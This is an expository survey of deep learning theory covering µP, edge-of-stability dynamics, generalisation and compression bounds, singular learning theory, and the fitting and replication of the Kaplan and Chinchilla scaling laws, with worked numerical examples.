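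The argument for µP concerns infinite width, so it does not give the width at which the best learning rate stops changing much. The method saves money only if networks of that width are cheap to train. Simon and colleagues point to recent work suggesting that a few statistics of the network settle quickly as width grows under µP and largely determine the best settings, which would partly fill this gap in the argument.

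Kosson and colleagues found a more serious problem when they measured whether weight updates reinforce one another during the training of LLaMA-style language models. The updates did so in the way µP assumes only briefly at the start. After that, their advantage over the existing weights no longer grew with width, so dividing the learning rate by the width factor makes the wide network's representations change too slowly.

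Yet the learning rate still transferred well in some of their runs because of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. After a while, the shrinking balances the growth from the updates, and the size of an update relative to the weights settles at a value proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. Suppose a network becomes four times as wide and µP divides η by 4. If λ stays the same, the relative updates eventually halve, as µP prescribes. If the engineer also multiplies λ by 4, ηλ doesn't change, and the relative updates end up the same size as in the narrow network. In runs with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the learning rate transferred well with the adjusted decay and poorly without the adjustment.

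The practice that works therefore overrides µP's own rule for most of training. Kosson and colleagues conclude that µP acts mainly as a warm-up, a period of smaller steps at the start, and they could get most of its benefit from a stronger explicit warm-up. The theory's aim seems right, since learning rates transferred when the representations changed at the same relative rate at every width. But successful transfer is weaker evidence for the infinite-width calculation than it first appeared.

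### Are finite networks approximations to infinite ones?

Many theorists believe that a practical network is a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis, by analogy with problems such as weather forecasting, where a computer replaces continuous space and time with a grid and gets closer to the true solution as the grid gets finer. On this view, a larger network performs better because it has a smaller discretisation error. The hypothesis implies that being finite usually makes a network worse, though it reduces the compute needed. A general benefit of finite size that can't be obtained in any other way would refute it.

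The hypothesis is still informal, partly because it's unclear which infinite network to compare with. Many deep networks, including transformers, add each layer's result to a running total. As depth grows, scaling each layer's contribution by 1/depth makes the total change smoothly from layer to layer, while scaling it by 1/√depth makes the total wander randomly. Transformers in these two limits learn qualitatively different solutions, and it isn't clear which limit matters more.

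Theorists also can't use the limit of infinitely many parameters to explain how the loss depends on model size, because a network that large can fit any fixed dataset perfectly. To explain scaling laws, they will probably need limits in which the model and the dataset grow together.

Kosson and colleagues trace the failure of µP's assumptions to batches that are large compared with the network's width. Such batches are common in practice, whereas the usual infinite-width limit assumes a width far larger than the batch. A real network might still approximate some infinite network, but not the one theorists used to derive µP.

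### The edge of stability

As the learning rate approaches zero, gradient descent approaches a smooth path called gradient flow. Real training does not stay close to this path, even when every step uses the whole dataset.

Sharpness is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. Formally, it is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For a bowl with loss ½Sx², the sharpness is S, and each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηS. With η = 0.01 and S = 150, the factor is −0.5, so x changes sign and halves at every step, and it converges. With S = 210, the factor is −1.1, so x changes sign and grows 10% in size at every step, and it diverges. The boundary is S = 2/η, which here is 200.

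Classical theory therefore assumes that the sharpness stays below 2/η. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found that in neural networks it typically rises to 2/η and then hovers there, a condition they called the edge of stability. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) shows this in a vision transformer, an image-recognition network, trained with η = 0.01. Its sharpness reached 2/η, which is 200, at around step 2,900. The weights then began to oscillate and the loss rose. Training looked likely to diverge, but the sharpness dropped below 200 and the oscillations died down. The sharpness stayed close to 200 for the rest of training, while the loss fell over the long run.

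We can see why in a network-free example with two parameters and the loss

L(x, y) = ½yx²

The loss ½x²y has a valley whose floor lies along x = 0 and whose sharpness there is y. Its slope in the y direction is ½x², so each step of gradient descent lowers y by ½ηx². Suppose η = 0.01 and training starts at y = 210 and x = 1. At first y falls by only 0.005 per step, while x changes sign and grows in magnitude by about 10%. Once the magnitude of x reaches about 14, y is falling by about 1 per step. It soon drops below 2/η = 200, and x then shrinks. The oscillation in x has moved the parameters to a flatter part of the valley.

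The same thing happens in a real network because of a term that classical analyses leave out. If the weights are displaced by a distance x from their average position w, along the direction u of greatest curvature, the gradient is approximately

∇L(w) + xS(w)u + ½x²∇S(w)

The middle term makes the weights oscillate, and it averages to zero because x is positive as often as negative. The last term contains x², which is never negative, so it always pushes towards lower sharpness. In the two-parameter valley nothing pushed the sharpness back up, but in a real network the ordinary gradient usually does, and the two effects balance at a sharpness of 2/η.

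Cohen and colleagues turned this into an equation for the smoothed path, which they call the central flow:

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

It is gradient flow with an added penalty on curvature, and σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation. They find σ² by requiring that the sharpness stay at 2/η once it gets there, which leaves only one possible value:

σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖²

The flow follows the downhill direction after removing the part that would make the loss sharper. Several directions often reach the boundary together, and the full version of the equation handles all of them.

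The central flow predicts the path of the weights, the size of the oscillations and the smoothed loss curve. In the vision transformer, the real weights stayed close to the predicted path, while plain gradient flow drifted further and further away. The oscillations were also predicted accurately. Predictions were similarly good for other architectures and for RMSProp, an optimiser that works like Adam without momentum. The central flow also explains why the training loss can go up without anything being wrong. The training loss is the sum of a steadily falling loss along the central flow and a fluctuating contribution from the oscillations.

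This is probably the closest match between a calculation and the weights of a realistic network. But the derivation is informal, and its premise that the sharpness stays at 2/η comes partly from observation. It covers only training on the whole dataset at every step, whereas language models train on random batches. Researchers have proved that the sharpness rises in deep linear networks, but they can't yet explain quantitatively why it rises in realistic ones. Following the central flow also requires computing the actual network's gradients all along the path, so it describes a training run without giving a shortcut to the final loss.

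For the Discretization Hypothesis, the result is mixed. Finite steps have a lasting effect that gradient flow doesn't capture, and the lower curvature they produce sometimes seems to help a network perform on new data. But the effect is equivalent to a penalty in a smooth equation, and someone could in principle add that penalty directly, so this benefit wouldn't by itself refute the hypothesis.

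### Networks that are nonlinear in both ways

Real networks are nonlinear in both their parameters and the data, whereas deep linear networks are nonlinear only in their parameters and kernel methods only in the data. Simon and colleagues' list of open problems starts with finding a general solvable model that has both nonlinearities. So far there are only partial answers. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) builds on the calculations for deep linear networks to describe feature learning in ReLU networks, and several other teams have solved networks whose activation function σ squares its input.

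The most complete recent solution is by Barbier and colleagues. It appeared in *Physical Review X* in July 2026, according to the newspaper Primorski dnevnik. They consider ordinary networks with a nonlinear σ, a width proportional to the number of inputs, and about as many training examples as parameters. This last condition is difficult to analyse, but it forces the network to adapt to its data. They point out that language models are loosely similar, since the most efficient way to train them increases parameters and tokens in equal proportion.

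In their set-up, a "teacher" network with random weights labels random inputs, and a "student" network of the same shape learns from the labels. They calculate the lowest error that any method could achieve with a given amount of data. With little data, a one-hidden-layer student can at best approximate the teacher by a quadratic function, without identifying any of its neurons. Beyond a critical amount, the student's neurons begin to align with individual neurons of the teacher. As the data increase, they align first with those that most influence the teacher's output. Deep linear networks show a similar order, but over the course of training. In deeper networks, the student needs more data to recover the later layers than those nearest the input.

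Training doesn't always reach the lowest possible error. When the teacher's output weights took only a few distinct values, the algorithms the team tested, including Adam, got stuck at solutions where the neurons had not aligned. The researchers argue that for many teachers, the time needed to escape grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

They derived the formulas with the replica method, a technique from physics that usually gives correct answers but isn't rigorous, and they have proved only part of a special case. They checked the results against simulations, some of which used images of handwritten digits as inputs. The formulas don't yet cover the standard choices of σ for networks with three or more hidden layers. The student is also given its teacher's exact architecture, which is a big advantage over a language model, because no known network generated human text.

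Barbier and colleagues' theory gives the best possible result for a nonlinear network but doesn't describe how the network learns during training. Saxe and colleagues' equation describes the whole course of training for a network that can learn only linear functions. Nobody has a general model that gives both the best possible result and the course of training for a deep nonlinear network, and neither calculation starts from real text.

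## Do statistics, compression and loss-landscape geometry explain why networks generalise?

We can ask why a finished network generalises to data it was not trained on without following its training step by step. Researchers have tried to explain generalisation by counting the network's parameters, compressing the network, and measuring the shape of the loss landscape around it.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) splits a language model's loss on new text into the irreducible loss, the amount by which the training loss exceeds the irreducible loss, and the generalisation gap, which is the loss on new text minus the training loss. When a model sees its training text only once or a few times, the gap is extremely small compared with the other two parts. A complete theory of the gap would therefore not explain why the training loss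 falls as a power law.

### Counting parameters

The simplest guarantee starts from a fixed list of M functions that training could produce, each with a loss between 0 and 1 on every example. The chance that one particular function does better on m independent training examples than on new data by more than g, purely by luck, is at most e^(−2mg²). Training picks from all M functions, so we multiply this chance by M. If we accept a total failure probability of δ, the gap is at most

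g = √[(ln M + ln 1/δ) / 2m]

A network with N parameters of 16 bits each can compute at most 2^(16N) functions, so ln M is about 11N. With 1,000 parameters, a million examples and δ = 0.01, the gap is at most 0.07, which is a useful guarantee. With 10 million parameters, the bound rises to 7.4, which is useless because the loss can't exceed 1. Subtler measures of what a network can fit don't give a useful guarantee either, since standard networks can memorise even random labels.

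Classical statisticians also recommended an intermediate number of parameters, because too few miss the pattern and too many fit the noise. Lavie and colleagues use an example without a network to show where this advice fails. They fit a smooth curve to n noisy points with a sum of p polynomials of increasing degree. The error on new points first falls as p grows, then rises as the fit starts to follow the noise. It peaks at p = n, where only one combination of the polynomials passes through every point, and that combination usually swings wildly between them. Past the peak the error falls again, even though the fit still passes through every noisy point. Researchers call this pattern double descent.

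When p is larger than n, infinitely many combinations fit the points perfectly, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest coefficients. In the standard definition of these polynomials, the degree-10 polynomial needs a coefficient about 4.6 times as large as the constant's to have the same average size. The solution therefore relies mainly on low degrees to capture the curve, while the high degrees add small corrections to reach the noisy points. Networks in the kernel regime behave in much the same way.

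The number of parameters is a poor measure of complexity, and it matters less than which well-fitting function training selects. Double descent is less directly relevant to large language models, which don't fit their training text perfectly. They train on about 20 tokens per parameter when compute is divided most efficiently between model size and training data.

### Short descriptions

Networks may favour simple functions before they see any data. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, tested this by giving networks random weights and recording which functions of yes-or-no inputs they computed. The probability of getting a given function was at most roughly 2^(−aK), where K measures the number of bits needed to describe the function. For suitable starting weights, a was 1.

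There are about 2^K functions with a description of K bits, so a = 1 just cancels the growth in their number, and simple functions keep a fair share of the probability. When Mingard lowered a by changing the variance of the starting weights, complicated functions outweighed the simple ones and the networks generalised poorly. He reports that the predictions also hold for networks trained with standard optimisers. This is good evidence that the bias towards simple functions matters, although functions of yes-or-no inputs are very different from text.

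A compression bound gives a stronger guarantee of generalisation for a model with a shorter description. Before seeing the data, we fix a code that gives every possible model its own description. Since few models can have short descriptions, a model with a short one is unlikely to fit the data by luck. In the formula for g, the length of the trained model's description in nats replaces ln M, so even a network with 10 million parameters can have a useful guarantee if it compresses well. A network that has memorised random labels gets no useful guarantee, because its description must contain all the information in the labels and therefore can't be short.

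Language models pose a further difficulty because the tokens in a document aren't independent. If we count whole documents as examples, a modern model has hundreds of times more parameters than examples. According to Finzi and colleagues, earlier work obtained a useful guarantee only by compressing models by a factor of more than 100, which made them perform much worse.

Finzi and colleagues instead ask how much the loss would change if someone redrew each token from the true distribution while keeping the preceding text. This lets them count every token. They compress the model by quantisation, which means rounding each parameter to one of a few values so that it takes only b bits. Their bound is

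loss of compressed model ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. C is almost exactly (N/D) b ln 2, the length of the description in nats per training token. Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token around the value the model expects. The term √(2C) pays for mixing a little random guessing into the predictions, so that no token gets a probability near zero. The quantisation gap is the loss added by rounding.

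For a typical case they take 50,000 possible tokens, 3 bits per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, so C is about 1/9.

| Term | Nats per token |
|---|---|
| C ln V | 1.22 |
| Σ√C, with Σ = 0.1 | 0.03 |
| √(2C) | 0.47 |
| Quantisation gap | 0.10 |
| Total | about 1.8 |

The training loss in this example is about 2 nats, so the compressed model's loss is at most about 3.8. Random guessing would give a loss of about 11. The guarantee is therefore informative, but it is very loose, since the gap is tiny in practice. It also directly covers only new tokens in contexts from the training data, not whole new documents.

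Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound at 4 bits per parameter on Pythia, a family of open language models with published training data. The bound improved as the models grew from 70 million parameters into the billions. They left out the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters, because it didn't quantise properly. However, the two largest terms, C ln V and √(2C), don't shrink with scale if b and the ratio N/D stay fixed.

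To get a measure of complexity that does shrink, Finzi and colleagues estimated the information in a model from its loss curve. Suppose a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes each token using the current model's predictions, and both then train on it. By the end, the receiver has the text and the trained model. The length of the whole message is the sum of the losses along the way. Subtracting the length of the same text encoded with the finished model gives an upper limit on the information in the model.

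If the loss follows a scaling law in the data, this limit grows as D^(1−α_D). With α_D = 0.37, ten times as much data multiplies the limit by 4.3, so the information per token falls to 43% of what it was. A direct fit to Pythia's loss curves gave similar growth, with an exponent of about 0.5. At Pythia's sizes, the limit is worse than counting 4 bits per parameter, but Finzi and colleagues expect it to become better at roughly 20 to 30 billion parameters.

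This argument can't explain the scaling law, because it assumes the exponent α_D. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that a different loss curve would imply a different rate of information transfer. Even with α_D assumed, their bound on the generalisation gap falls only as D^(−α_D/2), because of the √(2C) term. They suspect that a better proof would remove the factor of one half from the exponent.

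### The information bottleneck

A network can also simplify its activations while its weights remain complicated. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured the mutual information of a hidden layer with the input and with the correct label, which is the number of bits the layer's activations reveal about each. In small tanh networks, both quantities rose at first, then the information about the input fell while the information about the label stayed high. They proposed that the randomness of training on small batches caused this compression phase, and that the compression explained why networks generalise.

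In 2018, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues tested each part of this claim in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*. They found the compression phase in tanh networks but generally not in ReLU or linear ones. It also appeared when they trained on the whole dataset at every step, so random batches weren't the cause. Compression and generalisation could each occur without the other.

The difference between tanh and ReLU comes partly from how researchers measure the information. They sort the activations into bins and treat two activations in the same bin as identical. Suppose a neuron receives an input of 1 or 2. With a weight of 0.5, tanh turns these into 0.46 and 0.76, which fall into different bins. If the weight grows to 5, both outputs are almost 1 and share a bin, so the measured information drops. A ReLU neuron with the same weight would output 5 and 10, which still fall into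 different bins.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby disputed the ReLU measurements, but the original claim has not held up as a general explanation. A weaker version is more plausible, because Saxe, Bansal and colleagues did find that networks discard input information irrelevant to the task, though this happens while they are fitting the data and not in a separate phase afterwards. Neither version gives a value for α_D.

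### The volume of good solutions

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded, measures complexity by how much of parameter space gives a low loss. Bayesian learning weights each parameter setting w by e^(−nL(w)), where n is the number of training examples and L is the average loss on them. The free energy is minus the logarithm of the total weight:

F = −ln ∫ e^(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw ≈ nL(w*) + λ ln n

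Here φ is the weighting before any data arrive, w* is the best setting in the region, and λ is the learning coefficient. Only settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the best contribute much. Their volume shrinks roughly as (1/n)^λ, so its negative logarithm is about λ ln n, with a smaller correction in ln ln n.

In a regular model, each parameter setting gives a different function and the loss has an ordinary bowl at its minimum. Then λ is half the number of parameters. For the two-parameter loss w₁² + w₂², the settings with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. The loss w₁²w₂² is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the good settings form a cross along the two axes. Within a square where both parameters run from −1 to 1, the shares of settings with low loss are very different:

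| Loss below | Share for w₁² + w₂² | Share for w₁²w₂² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

Each time ε is divided by 100, the disc's share also falls by a factor of 100. The cross's share falls by a factor of 5.9 the first time and 7.1 the second, and this factor approaches 10, the square root of 100, as ε shrinks. So λ = ½ for the cross, as if it had one parameter.

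The free energy increases with a solution's complexity, λ. Suppose one solution has λ = 50 and another has λ = 10 but a loss 0.01 higher. The simpler solution has the lower free energy until 0.01n exceeds 40 ln n, at about n = 43,000 examples. Bayesian learning then switches to the more accurate solution.

Neural networks are singular partly because of a trivial symmetry. With ReLU, we can double a neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing weights without changing the function the network computes. In the 2024 AXRP podcast episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a leading researcher in the field, agrees that this symmetry alone would be a boring technicality. A commenter on the blog post *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* raised the related objection that the VC dimension, a classical measure of complexity, already counts the behaviours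 a model can produce, so redundant parameters don't inflate it.

That objection seems right about redundancy, but λ also has the advantage of depending on the data and the particular solution. It can be low for a network that has found a pattern and high for the same network after it has memorised noise, while the VC dimension is the same in both cases.

The learning coefficient λ also connects geometry to compression. If a solution occupies a large volume, we can describe its parameters with less precision. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) prove in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that a suitable code for the model and n examples needs about λ ln n nats more than a code based on the true distribution. They also argue, less formally, that the bits needed per parameter should grow in proportion to λ.

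They tested this on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, reducing the number of values each parameter could take until the loss rose by 0.5 nats. Checkpoints with a higher estimated λ needed more values, and the relation was nearly linear over a wide range of checkpoints (R² = 0.98). The fit leaves out some checkpoints, and a rise of 0.5 nats is large for a theory about very small increases in loss. Still, the result is useful evidence that the estimates reflect a real property of the models, because nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer to check them against.

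### How λ changes during training

To estimate λ, researchers start from the trained weights w* and let them wander, using gradient steps with added noise and a pull back towards w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss while wandering − loss at w*)

where β sets how strongly the loss holds the weights back. In a regular model, each parameter contributes about ½, while a direction in which the loss stays flat contributes nothing. If nβ = 30 and the loss rises by 2 nats on average, λ̂ is 60.

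The definition of λ requires w* to be a local minimum, and a language model's weights probably aren't at one. In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) offer a partial explanation of why the estimate, λ̂, seems to work anyway. They break the distribution of text into patterns of decreasing strength and prove that, under certain conditions, λ̂ is insensitive to the weakest. The estimate then applies to a simplified version of the distribution, for which w* may be much closer to a minimum. Increasing β makes λ̂ sensitive to weaker patterns, such as rarer pairs of tokens.

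It is uncertain whether their conditions hold in practice. For the settings used with the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, one condition requires the curvature of the loss to stay below 30. Chen and Murfet found no measurements of this curvature for large transformers, but it had reached 150 in an image network with only 270,000 parameters.

Developmental interpretability uses such estimates to study how structure forms during training. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked λ̂ in a small language model and used its plateaus to divide training into five stages. In the first stage, the model learned which tokens commonly follow one another. In the second, it learned longer common phrases and began to use token positions.

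During the next two stages, the model formed a circuit for repeating earlier text. Attention components called previous-token heads formed first, which let the model record which token came before each position. The model then formed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that came after it. The researchers found no significant change to match the fifth stage, and *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) still lists that stage's main changes as undetermined.

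The match is encouraging because λ̂ uses no information about attention heads. But the researchers found the stage boundaries first and then looked for changes that coincided with them. The estimate can help researchers choose when in training to look inside a network, but they still have to identify the circuit separately.

### An exponent of one

Singular learning theory predicts a curve of loss against data. In Bayesian learning, the expected loss on the next example is the increase in free energy when the number of training examples, n, grows by one. The free energy contains a term λ ln n, where λ is the learning coefficient. This term grows by about λ/n with each example, so the loss exceeds its eventual value by about λ/n. The excess therefore falls with an exponent of 1 whatever the value of λ, and doubling the data halves it. With an exponent of 0.37, halving the excess takes about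 6.5 times as much data.

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) noted that most earlier theoretical work predicted scaling exponents of 0.5 or 1, but it measured exponents from 0.07 to 0.35 on real tasks. *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression* (2024) points out that standard bounds from classical statistics include a variance error, which should grow with the number of parameters and eventually raise the loss, but fitted scaling laws contain no such term.

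One reply is that λ/n applies only once a fixed model has plenty of data. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) assigns an exponent of 1 to this variance-limited regime and distinguishes it from a resolution-limited regime, in which more data reveal finer detail and the exponent can be smaller. Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) likewise associates exponents of 0.5 and 1 with finite-dimensional models, and constructs a toy model that can produce any positive exponent. This reply removes the contradiction, but it also means that the basic singular result does not cover language models.

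The blog post *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* argues in more detail that this range is out of reach. Its example is a tanh network with 256 parameters that learns to output zero. The post argues that λ̂ would settle at its theoretical limit only with an astronomically large dataset. At the smaller dataset sizes in the post's experiment, λ̂ grew roughly as (ln n)².

After Watanabe pointed out that *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* gave the wrong limit for this network, its author conceded the error in the comments. The author also agreed that a linear network has a much lower λ, but maintained that the central argument still holds. It probably does for this kind of network, though the author acknowledges in the post that the rate of growth rests on a heuristic and that the sampling is finicky.

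A growing λ can lower the exponent, but growth as (ln n)² doesn't lower it enough. Between one million and ten million examples, the excess loss would still fall with an effective exponent of about 0.87. To get 0.37, λ would have to grow as n^0.63. Finzi and colleagues' limit on the information in a model grows at that rate, but they derived the rate by assuming the scaling law.

None of these replies derives such growth for text. When a commenter suggested Chen and Murfet's paper as an answer, the post's author replied that the paper simplifies the data and keeps the purely geometric view of the landscape. The paper may still offer a starting point. If λ̂ reflects weaker patterns as data increases, its growth should depend on how many patterns text contains at each strength, which researchers could try to measure without training a network.

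## What do the scaling laws say, and how firm are they?

The α_D of 0.37, which is hard to explain with singular learning theory, comes from 240 training runs whose losses researchers had to recover from the colours of dots in a published chart. The team that made the chart had reported 0.28, and two years before that, another team had reported 0.095. Anyone who wants to derive the exponent needs to know which value the derivation should match, and much of the disagreement comes from how people fitted the curves.

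### From Baidu to Chinchilla

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, researchers at Baidu trained networks on subsets of a dataset, each about twice as large as the last, and searched for the best model size for each. The error fell as a power of the amount of data in all four fields they tried. The exponents were about 0.07 for predicting words, 0.09 for predicting characters, 0.13 for translation, 0.30 for speech recognition and 0.31 for classifying images. Two quite different architectures for predicting words had nearly the same exponent, so the researchers concluded that a better architecture lowers the curve without making it steeper.

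About two years later, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on up to 23 billion tokens. They fitted one formula for when model size is the bottleneck and another for when data is:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

Doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by about 5%. The network's shape mattered much less than its size, since changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly.

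Kaplan and colleagues also asked how to divide a fixed amount of compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, between model size and data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four to calculate the gradient, so the compute C for N parameters and D tokens is roughly 6ND. They found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27. By their estimate, the best use of ten times the compute is to train a model about 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text.

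Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, disagreed. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. At the time, developers trained most large models on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters, so it was trained on about one token per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. As they had expected, Chinchilla predicted every part of a large collection of test text better than Gopher did. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because Chinchilla also had a better optimiser and its larger training set may have included more of the test text.

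### The formula at work

Hoffmann and colleagues combined both bottlenecks in one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α_N + B/D^α_D

E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss that even a perfectly trained transformer would have because it has only N parameters. The third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens, each seen once. With their published constants, the formula is

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

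For Chinchilla, N^0.34 is about 4,870 and D^0.28 is about 2,520, so the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94 nats. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of 14% would have the same loss. A perfect model's loss of 1.69 corresponds to 18%.

Doubling Chinchilla's data would multiply the data term by 2^(−0.28), or 0.82, which lowers the loss by about 0.03 nats. Halving the term would take about twelve times as much data. For Gopher, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99 nats. Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's extra parameters lower the loss by 0.03 nats, but its smaller dataset raises it by 0.09.

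Hoffmann and colleagues had theoretical reasons for adding up separate terms, but the same reasoning suggested both exponents would be about 0.5. The exponents they measured were lower, and they did not derive those values from theory.

### Dividing a compute budget

Suppose the compute is fixed and we make the model 1% larger. The parameter term shrinks by α_N percent. We can now afford 1% less data, so the data term grows by α_D percent. At the best split, these two changes cancel:

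α_N · A/N^α_N = α_D · B/D^α_D

Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving for N gives

N_opt = G (C/6)^a, with a = α_D/(α_N + α_D) and G = (α_N A / α_D B)^(1/(α_N + α_D))

The best amount of data is C/(6N_opt), which grows as C^(1−a). If the two exponents are equal, a is one half, and parameters and tokens grow in proportion.

With the published constants, a is 0.45. For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ operations, the formula gives an optimum of 32 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, with a predicted loss of 1.931 nats. Using 70 billion parameters with the same budget more than doubles the model size but raises the predicted loss only to 1.938. Engineers can therefore miss the best split with little effect on the loss, but such a flat minimum is also hard to locate from noisy measurements.

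The advice to grow model size and training data equally doesn't depend on the formula. Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated a in two more direct ways. They recorded which model had the lowest loss at each level of compute (a = 0.50), and they varied the model size at nine fixed compute budgets to find the size with the lowest loss at each (a = 0.49). The second method gave similar results on a different collection of web text and on computer code. Both methods gave about 20 tokens per parameter. The formula gave a much higher ratio, which should have been a warning that something was wrong with its constants.

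### The replication

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found out what had gone wrong in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They didn't have the original measurements, so they extracted the position and colour of each dot from one of the original paper's charts and converted them into model size, compute and loss. They then excluded five runs with unusually high losses and refitted the formula to the remaining 240.

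The exponent α_D rose to 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02, and the floor E rose to 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. α_N hardly changed. The estimates changed partly because the original fitting software had stopped before reaching the best constants, since the team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. One of the lead authors later confirmed this. The other cause was that the team had rounded α_D from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

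We can see the effect by calculating Chinchilla's loss with each set of constants:

| Constants | E | Parameter term | Data term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Original fit, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 |
| Replication | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The total losses differ by at most 0.05 nats, but the data term in the replication is less than half the published one. A higher floor leaves less reducible loss, which then has to fall more steeply to match the same measurements. A set of runs can therefore determine the total loss quite well and still leave a lot of doubt about its parts.

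For Gopher's compute budget, the optimal model size is about 40 billion parameters using the unrounded original constants, and about 72 billion, or 18 tokens per parameter, using the replication's. The replication therefore supports the way Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, but it changes the exponent that theorists want to derive.

Besiroglu and colleagues worked from a chart whose colour scale has only 256 shades, so they could read each loss only to within about 0.01 nats, and they recovered 245 of the 400 or more runs. Their estimate of 0.37 is still clearly better than the original 0.28. The original fit also reported that a lay between 0.454 and 0.455, and they calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

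### The missing floor

Kaplan and colleagues' formulas have no E term. They noted that the loss must flatten out eventually, but they saw no sign of this in the range they tested and fitted straight lines to the logarithm of the total loss.

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula shows how ignoring the floor changes the measured exponent. With unlimited data, the formula gives losses of 2.46, 2.04 and 1.85 for models with 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion parameters. Without subtracting the floor, the slope of log L against log N is 0.08 in size between the first two models and 0.04 between the last two, although the formula's exponent is 0.34. The 0.08 is very close to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076. This shows that such different exponents can describe similar curves, but it doesn't prove that the two teams' measurements agree, because they used different text and tokenisers.

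Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, tested the effect of leaving out the floor on six Pythia models trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The omission nearly halved the exponent and increased the squared error of the fit almost tenfold. They write that, in practice, it can easily make an exponent less than half its correct value.

A theory that derives an α_D near 0.1 for the reducible loss may therefore be matching an artefact. The small language exponents from 2017 may also be artefacts, since the Baidu researchers hadn't found a floor in any of their real tasks.

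### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace most of the large difference between the two teams' recommended model sizes to how the teams counted parameters. The missing floor doesn't explain the difference, because adding a constant to every loss doesn't change which model is best.

A language model has an embedding table, which converts each token in the vocabulary into a list of numbers. Hoffmann and colleagues counted the table as part of N. Kaplan and colleagues left it out, for the understandable reason that the loss then followed a single trend for networks of different depths. If the ratio of width to depth stays fixed, the table grows in proportion to the width, while the rest of the network grows as the cube of the width. Pearce and Song fitted this relation to the Chinchilla models:

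total parameters = n + 47,491 · n^(1/3)

where n is the number of parameters outside the table. At n = 1 billion, the table makes up under 5% of the total. At n = 1 million, it makes up over 80%.

Suppose the best amount of data is always proportional to the total number of parameters, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. When n grows from 1 million to 10 million, the total grows only from 5.7 to 20.2 million, or 3.5 times, so the data also grow 3.5 times. Someone who leaves the table out of the count sees a model 10 times larger and compute 35 times larger, and would conclude that model size grows as C^0.65, even though the exponent for total parameters is 0.50.

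Leaving the table out of the compute also changes which model seems best for a given budget. Pearce and Song took this into account when they used the Chinchilla formula to simulate 20 models across Kaplan and colleagues' range of sizes. They got an exponent of 0.74 with the original constants and 0.78 with the replication's, close to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73. They then trained five tiny models, and the exponent was 0.49 when they counted the table and 0.74 when they didn't.

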